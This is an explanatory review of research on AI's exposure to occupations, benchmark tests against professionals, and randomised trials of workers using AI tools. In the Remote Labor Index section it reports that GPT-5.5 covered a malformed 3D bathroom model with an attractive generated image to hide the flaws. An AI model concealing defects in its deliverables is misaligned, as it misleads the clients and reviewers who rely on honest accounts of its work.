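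In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure to AI was 94 percent, but the exposure observed in usage data was 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were at 67 percent, and financial analysts were also among the most exposed. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and motorcycle mechanics, had no observed exposure.

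Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more than the unexposed group, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of that group. Like the Eloundou scores, the usage data indicate that AI mainly reaches better-paid, better-educated workers.

Some of the gap between what AI could do in theory and what people use it for will close as more people adopt it, but Massenkoff and McCrory also point to legal limits, missing software and the need to check results. For example, raters marked authorising drug refills as directly exposed, but the usage records did not show Claude doing it. Low use can also mean that people do the task with a competitor's product.

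The records cover one company's customers, and programmers are heavily over-represented among them. Anthropic also has an interest in the results, because it sells Claude and gains if employers believe that AI can do valuable work. It may also gain if the public sees AI as helping workers more than replacing them. Outsiders can download the task-level figures but not the conversations behind them. A study of Microsoft's Copilot assistant also found use concentrated in information work, which makes the broad pattern more credible, though Microsoft sells AI too.

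### Automating and complementary use

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into five patterns. Two count as automating use: giving Claude a whole task, and asking for changes until the result is acceptable. Three count as complementary use: developing a piece of work with Claude, having Claude check the user's own work, and learning. The difference between the two categories is small. For example, someone who asks for an email and then for a more casual version counts as automating, even though they are still directing the work.

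Anthropic reports that complementary use on Claude's consumer site rose from 47 percent of conversations in August 2025 to 52 percent in November, while automating use fell from 49 to 45 percent. PPC Land, a trade publication, puts the complementary share at 53 percent for February 2026.

Businesses that build Claude into their own software use it differently. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 percent of their use was automating. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the automating share of this traffic had dropped sharply by February. Over the same period, coding work moved into this channel, largely through Claude Code, a programming agent that breaks a job into many small requests. PPC Land attributes the drop to how the workflows were classified, so it does not necessarily mean that businesses were delegating less.

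The latest edition, from June 2026, gives no overall split but offers better evidence on delegation. Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat products, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kind of work. A typical chat took 13 rounds of conversation to produce a blog post, while a typical Claude Code session took a single instruction. Automation can therefore grow while the split on the consumer site stays steady, if people move the work they want to delegate to other products.

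Conversations with Claude about tasks from highly paid occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those about low-paid work, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. Anthropic suggests that this closer collaboration looks more like helping workers than displacing them. But people may also need more turns because AI does difficult work less reliably, in which case the extra human effort could shrink as models improve.

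### Which tasks AI can be trained to do

Most scores rate what AI can do at the time of the study, so they go out of date quickly. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) instead rates how easily developers could train AI to do each task by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and adjusts based on its score for each attempt. This method works best when a computer can simulate the task and check the result. For example, a computer can easily check whether code runs, but not whether psychotherapy worked.

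A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated 17,951 O*NET tasks. Tasks that need a human body, about 44 percent of the total, received a score of zero. The model rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how easily someone could verify the result, how quickly feedback arrives and how long a chain of decisions the task requires. To turn each task's average rating into a score out of 100, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink subtracted 1, divided by 9 and multiplied by 100, so an average rating of 7 becomes about 67. They then averaged the task scores in each occupation, weighting each task by its importance.

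Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Tax preparers scored 71. Computer and mathematical occupations had the highest average of any broad group, at 56, ahead of office support at 53 and business and finance at 50.

Exposure peaked in the upper middle of the pay scale. It averaged 34 in the lowest pay decile, 43 in the eighth and 39 in the highest. Mid-level employees scored 43, entry-level employees 37 and executives 34. These figures can't show whether juniors are more exposed than seniors in the same profession, because everyone in an occupation receives the same score, whether they are a trainee lawyer reviewing documents or a partner arguing cases.

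### How far the measures agree

The measures agree much better on manual work than on professional work. Across all occupations, the training-based index and the Eloundou half-weight score have a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only the tasks that don't need a body, the correlation fell to 0.38. With the Eloundou scores from human raters, it was −0.10. Much of the agreement across all occupations comes from both methods giving low scores to manual jobs such as dishwashing and stonemasonry.

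| Measure | What raises the score | Occupations near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, human raters | AI could halve the time for many tasks | Survey researchers, writers, translators |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | People already use Claude for the tasks, especially to automate them | Programmers, customer service representatives, data entry keyers |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Developers could train AI on the tasks cheaply | Data entry keyers, proofreaders, payroll clerks |

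Chief executives, musicians and microbiologists have above-median Eloundou scores but below-median scores on the training-based index. AI can save them time on documents, but the quality of a company strategy or a piece of music is hard to grade, and laboratory work is physical. When only digital tasks are counted, physicists, editors and writers have the same pattern of scores.

Air traffic controllers, nuclear reactor operators and railway conductors show the reverse. They write little, but instruments record the results of their decisions, so a simulator could supply plenty of feedback for training AI. AI may be able to learn their work, but handing it over may still be difficult because a mistake can kill people and regulators would have to approve the change.

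Exposure scores also depend on the rater. Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico had three language models apply the Eloundou standard in 2026. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had two more models repeat their ratings and found that the models' occupation scores correlated at about 0.97. Their index is therefore stable across those models, but models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes.

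Workers' estimates fall between theoretical and observed exposure. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in spring 2026 and asked what share of their tasks AI could do alone. Their estimates rose with both measures. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than newcomers, perhaps because they know more about what their jobs require or do a different mix of tasks. Thirty percent of respondents were in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4 percent of US employment, so the sample is far from typical.

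### Why a high score does not predict job loss

Exposure scores partly predict where people will use AI. The Eloundou scheme rates about 97 percent of the tasks Anthropic observed as feasible. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated average exposure for 141 countries and found that a country scoring 0.10 higher had about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. Part of that gap must come from income, because rich countries have more office jobs and better access to AI.

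Predicting AI use is much easier than predicting its effect on employment. An occupation's average exposure score does not show how exposure is spread across its tasks. Suppose half the tasks in one occupation are directly exposed and the rest are not exposed, while every task in another needs extra software and so counts as half exposed. Both occupations score 50 percent. Workers in the first can move to the unexposed tasks, but once someone builds the software, workers in the second may have no unexposed tasks left. Menaka Hampole and colleagues argued in 2025 that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers, but that concentrating it in a few tasks can offset the loss. The score also does not show whether the exposed tasks are the ones that require expertise, which in Autor and Thompson's model determines whether pay rises or falls.

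Gupta and Kumar think that task scores understate the danger, because AI agents can now carry out a whole workflow. An agent can find the cases, draft the memo and check the citations without handing anything back, so coordinating the work may not protect a paralegal whose tasks are 80 percent exposed. This is a serious objection to relying on coordination to protect jobs, but their score is weak support for it. They predict that 93 percent of the 236 occupations they studied will reach moderate risk in San Francisco by 2030. The prediction depends heavily on their assumption that adoption will rise from about 60 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2030. At those rates, an occupation with a score of 0.50 before adoption would move from 0.30, which they call low risk, to 0.46, which they call moderate, even if AI did not improve.

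Costs and the elasticity of demand also affect the outcome. Building a training environment is a fixed cost, so developers need a task that many people do or that employers pay a lot for. Some of the highest-scoring occupations on the training-based index are poorly paid, which weakens the case for investing. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink therefore present their index as a guide to where pressure may concentrate, not a forecast of employment.

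Observed exposure may be slightly better at predicting changes in employment. For each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, official US projections of an occupation's growth to 2034 are 0.6 points lower, while the Eloundou scores alone show no such relationship. But the growth figures are forecasts, and Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers by early 2026. They also cite an earlier study that estimated roughly a quarter of US jobs could move abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate.

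## Tests of AI systems on professional tasks

Exposure scores are based on estimates of what AI could do. A more direct method is to give AI systems real professional work, without a human partner, and compare the results with what professionals produced. The newest systems match or beat professionals on most self-contained documents and analyses, but still fail most complete freelance projects. In AI research, a model has overtaken experts at choosing experiments, a task that a computer can score quickly. Experts still rate research proposals written by models below the work that people publish.

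### GDPval: work products judged blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers an unusually wide range of professional work. Its 44 occupations range from lawyers and financial analysts to audio technicians. They are the highest-earning occupations done mainly on a computer in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each on average. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and the professional's own deliverable, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck.

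For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation ranked unlabeled deliverables from the AI and the professional, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In the first results, graders rated 47.6 percent of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the highest-scoring model, as good as or better than the professional's. OpenAI's own GPT-5 reached 38.8 percent. Its successor GPT-5.2 reached 70.9 percent in December 2025, according to the Towards AI newsletter *TAI #183*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

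These percentages depend on graders who often disagree. Two experts comparing the same pair of deliverables gave the same verdict 71 percent of the time. When other experts re-examined a sample of the tasks GPT-5 lost, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23 percent of cases. They rated about 29 percent of the losing deliverables as unfit for use, including about 3 percent that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the professional's.

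GDPval has become less useful for comparing AI with people. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists no GDPval score. The ranking in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* still uses the tasks but compares models only with one another, so it cannot show whether the best models now outperform professionals, or by how much. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, though the gaps are smaller than the margin of error. On the usual scale for such ratings, 1866 means that judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work to that of the reference model, rated 1600, about 82 percent of the time.

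### The Remote Labor Index: complete freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI can complete an entire commission. They collected 240 finished projects, mostly by paying freelancers on Upwork for samples of past work. The projects include architectural plans, product designs, animations, games and data analysis. Freelancers spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, though half the projects took less than 11.5 hours.

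An AI agent receives the brief and the client's files. Three reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, reached 2.5 percent, or six projects. At the freelancers' prices, it would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Reviewers found poor quality in 46 percent of the deliverables, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupt or unusable files in 18 percent. Videos were commonly cut short, including one that ran for 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes.

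By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The testers had also raised the budget from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, allowed up to 24 hours, and added a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the money ran out. Some of the gain therefore came from the new set-up rather than the model. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has no model newer than Fable 5, so current systems would probably score higher.

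### Why the same model can score 85 percent and 6 percent

Three generations of OpenAI models have taken both tests.

| Model | GDPval: as good as or better than the professional | Remote Labor Index: acceptable projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work tested. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the Remote Labor Index contains many projects in 3D modelling, video, sound and graphic design. Agents did comparatively well on the index's analytical work, with successes in report writing, data retrieval and code for interactive charts. The index's low automation rate is therefore better evidence about the prospects of animators and architects than about those of financial analysts.

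Agents also have trouble checking work that they need to look at or listen to. A language model can reread a memo, but to notice a missing wall in a floor plan it must open the file in the right software and inspect it. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to this weakness, which also affects AI graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and used an attractive picture from an image generator to hide the flaws. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built and tuned on earlier models passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.3 percent.

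GDPval's graders compare two unlabelled deliverables, while reviewers for the Remote Labor Index judge the AI's work against a professional's reference and may be stricter as a result. Using that reference also sets the human score at 100 percent by definition, although another freelancer given the same brief might sometimes fall short of the reference.

The time a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours and worse on longer ones, but on the Remote Labor Index, their success did not fall as projects got longer. Agents could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, yet they took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

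### Work at one research organisation

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standard they expect of a colleague. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent on the scoring checklists.

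In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. None met the employee standard. The test is closer to a real workplace than GDPval, but it covers a single organisation whose own staff set the standard. A score of 65 percent does not mean the models can replace 65 percent of an employee, because someone still has to find and supply what is missing from each piece of work.

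AI systems also score well below 100 percent on other new tests. Agents' Last Exam consists of tasks that a computer can grade, based on real past projects from 55 occupations, according to the newsletter *AI #172*. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 percent on it in September, compared with 53.6 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1 percent.

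The choice of occupations affects what such scores can show. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from official lists of occupations. Its own 206 tasks come from fields where the best models are expected to matter most, including law, finance, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest overall in November but did badly in software engineering. This approach suits a buyer choosing between models, but it is less suited to estimating displacement across the economy because it deliberately leaves out fields such as government and real estate.

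### Choosing experiments and proposing ideas

Professional judgement is harder to test than written work because there is often no reference answer. The most direct tests so far come from AI research, and they give opposite results for two kinds of judgement.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model plans a series of experiments. It contains eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate judgement from programming skill, it splits the work between two AI agents. The Researcher, the model under test, only describes experiments and interprets the results. The Coder, which is the same model in every run, writes the programs and reports back. Each run has 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

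Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, played the Researcher under the same limits and without AI help. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's score is the best expert's computing time divided by the model's for the same quality of result. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a result and the model reached it in 20, the model scores 2.

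Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It would typically have matched the best expert's result after about 17 hours. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. The efficiency score of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling relative to the experts about every 15 months.

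Opus 5.5's lead comes from efficient use of known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The experts produced none either. Most of their submissions also combined published methods, and 8 percent changed a component substantially. The experts were better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and then ignored any smaller improvement, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

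*IdeaTaste* (2026) found that models did less well at proposing research ideas. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that people published in 2026. The models chose the same problems and general methods as the human researchers but rarely the same specific approach. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI marked the AI proposals down most on their chance of success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed. The comparison probably favours people, because their ideas had already worked well enough to publish.

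### Why some judgement is easier to test and train

In TasteVal, a computer scores each result, usually in under ten minutes, and everyone can agree on what a better score is. The Researcher can try something, see the score and try again. Developers can also use this kind of quick, checkable feedback to train a model by reinforcement learning, which is why Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink gave such feedback so much weight in their exposure index.

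Research proposals are hard to judge by their results. A proposal may take years to carry out, the outcome depends partly on luck and on who does the work, and nobody learns what the rejected proposals would have produced. TASTE, a test of research judgement that Baig and colleagues published in 2026, therefore scores models against experts' preferences rather than results, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out. A model that disagrees with the experts could occasionally be right. Training a model on the same preferences would teach it the experts' mistakes along with their insight.

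Without a firm standard, a model's verdicts can also depend heavily on how someone words the request. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge whether research proposals are sound. Llama 3.3, an older open model from Meta, caught 5 percent of the proposals that experts considered weak. When prompted to be harsher, it caught 56 percent but also rejected about a quarter of the good ones. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording.

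TasteVal contains evidence that the scoring signal matters. In four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so models had to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts could see their scores, which puts the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. Still, most professional work resembles the version without a score.

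If quick feedback explains the difference between the two results, AI should be able to automate judgement sooner in professions where feedback is fast and measurable. A programmer who tunes a slow database, or a trader who tests a strategy against past prices, gets this kind of feedback, but a lawyer who advises a client to settle never finds out what the court would have decided. No test has yet compared these occupations directly.

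### One correct answer and the same answer every time

Most tests measure a model's average success rate. An employer who wants to hand over a task also needs to know whether the model will succeed every time. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, gives some evidence about this consistency. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 and 68.7 percent.

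Extra attempts raised GPT-6 Astra's score above 88 percent because nearly all its failures were on tasks that it solved in another attempt. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were on tasks that it did not solve in any of the four attempts. If 88 percent is the average over the four attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved between 54 and 84 percent of the tasks in all four. Extra attempts help an employer only if someone can tell which one succeeded. A supervisor cannot learn which tasks a model like GPT-6 Astra gets wrong and check only those, because it may fail a task that it solved before. Errors also build up over a long task. A job with 20 steps, each with a 97 percent chance of success, comes out entirely right only 54 percent of the time unless the model or a person catches mistakes.

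### What the tests leave out

Checking takes much of the time that AI saves. In GDPval a professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task, and graders needed 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the time an expert would need to try the model once, check the result and redo the task if it was not good enough:

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − *w*) × time to do the task by hand

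Here *w* is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough. The table shows the formula's results for several models. In the last two rows, the model is assumed to work as fast as GPT-5, which took about 4.5 minutes.

| Model | *w* | Minutes per task, with checking | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 | 0.87 times |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 360 | 1.12 times |
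| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 174 | 2.3 times |
| A model that is always good enough | 100% | 113 | 3.6 times |

GPT-5 produced its drafts 90 times as fast as a professional, but having an expert work from those drafts and check them saved only about a tenth of the time. If checking takes 109 minutes, even a model whose drafts were always good enough would make the expert no more than 3.6 times as fast. Checking may take less time in everyday work, because the 109 minutes comes from graders who were seeing a task for the first time. The calculation also ignores the time employers spend checking the work of human staff. Still, it means that the number of people a firm needs depends on how quickly they can check AI's work as well as on how good that work is.

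Some employers could skip the checking, and whether AI then saved them money would depend on the cost of rare catastrophic errors. GPT-5 lost 61 percent of its comparisons, and about 3 percent of the losing deliverables were catastrophic, or roughly one task in 55. A professional's work on the average task cost $361, so unchecked use would lose money if a catastrophic error cost more than about $20,000. For a model that lost 15 percent of comparisons, with the same share of losses being catastrophic, the threshold would be about $80,000. Mistakes in a merger contract or a cancer diagnosis can cost far more. The calculation leaves out the professionals' own serious errors, which GDPval did not measure.

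The tests also specify what the client wants, which professionals often have to work out for themselves. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42 percent of their length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to fill in the missing context. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles vague instructions better than earlier models and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, but it supports this with examples, not a score.

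Both of the main benchmarks exclude work that happens between people. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on conversation, confidential personal data, specialised company software or extensive tacit knowledge. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that requires talking to the client or working in a team. These exclusions cover much of a lawyer's or management consultant's working week. They also remove the connections between tasks that, in the models of expert jobs, make it expensive to automate one task and leave the rest to the expert. None of the tests requires anyone to sign the result and take responsibility for it, as an auditor or a doctor must.

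## Experiments that give professionals AI tools

Benchmarks such as GDPval compare an AI system with a professional, but in most workplaces the professional keeps the job and uses AI as a tool. Economists have studied this arrangement mainly through randomised trials. A lottery decides who gets the tool, so researchers can attribute differences between the groups' work to AI if they are too large to be chance. In most of these trials AI makes people faster or better, and those who do worst without it gain the most. Experienced specialists gain less and sometimes do worse with AI, as do people with open-ended problems who cannot tell good advice from bad.

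### Weaker performers usually gain most

Trials from before 2025 tested much weaker models than today's, so their effect sizes are out of date, but they established the pattern. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 453 college-educated professionals to write documents typical of their occupations, such as press releases. Everyone did the first task unaided, and a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT for the second. Autor reports that the ChatGPT group took 17 minutes on average and the control group took 27, and that evaluators gave the ChatGPT group 4.5 points out of 7 and the control group 3.8.

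In the control group, people who scored one point higher on the first task scored 0.41 points higher on the second. With ChatGPT, the gap was 0.14 points. Weak writers improved by one or two points while strong writers' scores stayed the same, and both saved about ten minutes. The tasks suited ChatGPT because they required clear and fairly generic prose but no specialist knowledge or exact facts.

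Customer support needs less training than law or programming, but two of the largest workplace studies of AI tools took place there. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 support agents at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages but not at random, so the researchers compared agents who already had it with agents who did not yet have it. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies during live chats. Agents who had it resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and less skilled agents about 30 percent more. The best agents gained little speed and gave slightly worse answers. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

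Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, because weaker agents began to write more like them. If so, it captured some of the best agents' tacit knowledge. The best agents also followed its suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Later versions may therefore have fewer good original answers to learn from.

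Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested an AI assistant at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired agents, chosen at random, had access to it. Access cut the time agents needed to identify a problem by 7.9 percent and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale.

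These effects look small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. To estimate the effect of using the tool, Ni and colleagues divided the effect of access by the increase in use that access caused. By this estimate, using the tool cut the time by 27.6 percent and raised ratings by 0.184 points. Customers came back with the same problem within three days as often as before, so the assistant made the service faster and more pleasant but didn't solve more problems.

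At Alibaba the weaker agents again gained most, but the top fifth got lower ratings with the tool, and more of their customers had to come back. Agents there handle several chats at once, and the top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each conversation. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked. All the agents, including the top performers, had been in the job for less than a year.

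Workplace trials compare people the same employer has selected, so they cannot show whether AI narrows the gap between people with more and less education. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* with 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45. In late 2025 the participants read an email from a fictional boss and several sources of information, then wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

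Cruces and colleagues measured scores in standard deviations of the scores of less-educated people who worked without AI. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 higher than the less educated. AI raised the more educated group's scores by 0.834 and the less educated group's by 1.242, so the gap fell to 0.139, which could be due to chance. People in both groups sent the AI assistant about three messages, but the more educated gave it more specific instructions, while the less educated more often pasted in its whole answer (70 percent versus 60 percent).

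If this result carried over to paid work, people with degrees would earn a smaller pay premium on tasks like this one. The experiment took about 20 minutes and required no knowledge of any firm or profession, so it is good evidence about general problem-solving but weak evidence about law or medicine.

AI may also narrow gaps between kinds of specialist. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas's running review of this research, describes a 2025 experiment with 776 employees of Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. Technical and commercial staff who worked without AI produced product ideas that leaned towards their own specialties, while the ideas of those who used it were more alike in their balance between the two.

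### When the stronger performers gain more

Whether AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers depends on the AI being right, or on people noticing when it is wrong. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and gave GPT-4 to a random group of them. On tasks chosen to be within the model's ability, consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more work and finished 25.1 percent faster. The weaker half improved by 43 percent and the stronger half by 17 percent. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's ability, many consultants trusted its confident wrong answer, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

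Much stronger models can now do many tasks that GPT-4 could not. But the consultants could not tell which tasks they could safely give it, and that problem remains as long as models fail unpredictably.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen group could ask a GPT-4 assistant for business advice over WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide. The assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. Performance improved by about 15 percent among owners whose businesses were already doing well, but fell by about 8 percent among those whose businesses were doing badly.

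Otis and colleagues found that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, weaker owners more often acted on generic advice that was wrong for their business. In the Argentine experiment, a participant could get a good score by copying a good answer, but a Kenyan shopkeeper also had to know whether the answer suited the shop, which is close to what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call payoff judgement. Experience should therefore stay valuable for longer in professional work that resembles running a shop than in work that resembles answering an email.

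### Experienced programmers

In three trials covering nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed code submissions by 26 percent, with larger gains for junior staff. But the share of successful test builds fell by 5.5 percentage points, and the number of submissions is an uncertain measure of output because AI may lead developers to split the same work into more pieces.

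*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a randomized trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the tasks were fixed, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each one. When it was, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

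Developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, across 246 tasks of about two hours each. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted a cut of 38 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues reviewed 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, which left AI little to add. The more lasting finding may be that skilled people misjudged the effect of AI on their own work, because surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves rely on that judgement.

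METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. The table shows the change in time per task when developers could use AI, so a negative number means AI saved time.

| Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

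Both newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10 percent of the time on seven of them and 90 percent on the other three. The true saving is 34 percent, but if the developer leaves out those three tasks, the researchers measure a saving of only 10 percent.

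METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made developers more likely to refuse. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR thinks it likely that AI sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Recruiting will probably get harder, because a trial of this kind needs people willing to do half their work without AI.

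### When adding a person helps and when it hurts

Most trials test whether AI improves a person's work, but displacement depends more on whether the person still improves the AI's work, because an employer has little reason to pay for hours that add nothing.

Noy and Zhang also had evaluators grade ChatGPT's raw answers. People who used ChatGPT scored no higher than ChatGPT alone. A third of them submitted its first answer unedited. The rest spent an average of 3.3 minutes editing, mostly making superficial changes, and the extra time did not raise their scores. In real work, a writer might add facts about the client that ChatGPT lacked, but these tasks did not call for any.

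Doctors using a model have also done worse than the model alone. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those with only the usual reference works scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases favour the model, because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. But the doctors still gained little from a model that outscored them on the same cases.

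In an experiment that Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues published in 2023, AI predictions did not reliably improve professional radiologists' accuracy, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own readings. Suppose a radiologist and an AI look at the same X-ray and each put the chance of pneumonia at 80 percent. If pneumonia had been as likely as not beforehand and the two judgements rested on separate evidence, the combined chance would be 94 percent. But if both rest on the same shadow in the image, the chance is still 80 percent. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a hospital would usually do better to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them decide together.

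Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite several other studies in which people assisted by AI made worse decisions than either did alone. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of more than 100 experiments. It found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better where people outperformed the AI and worse where the AI outperformed people. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, and the combination did better when the task was to create something.

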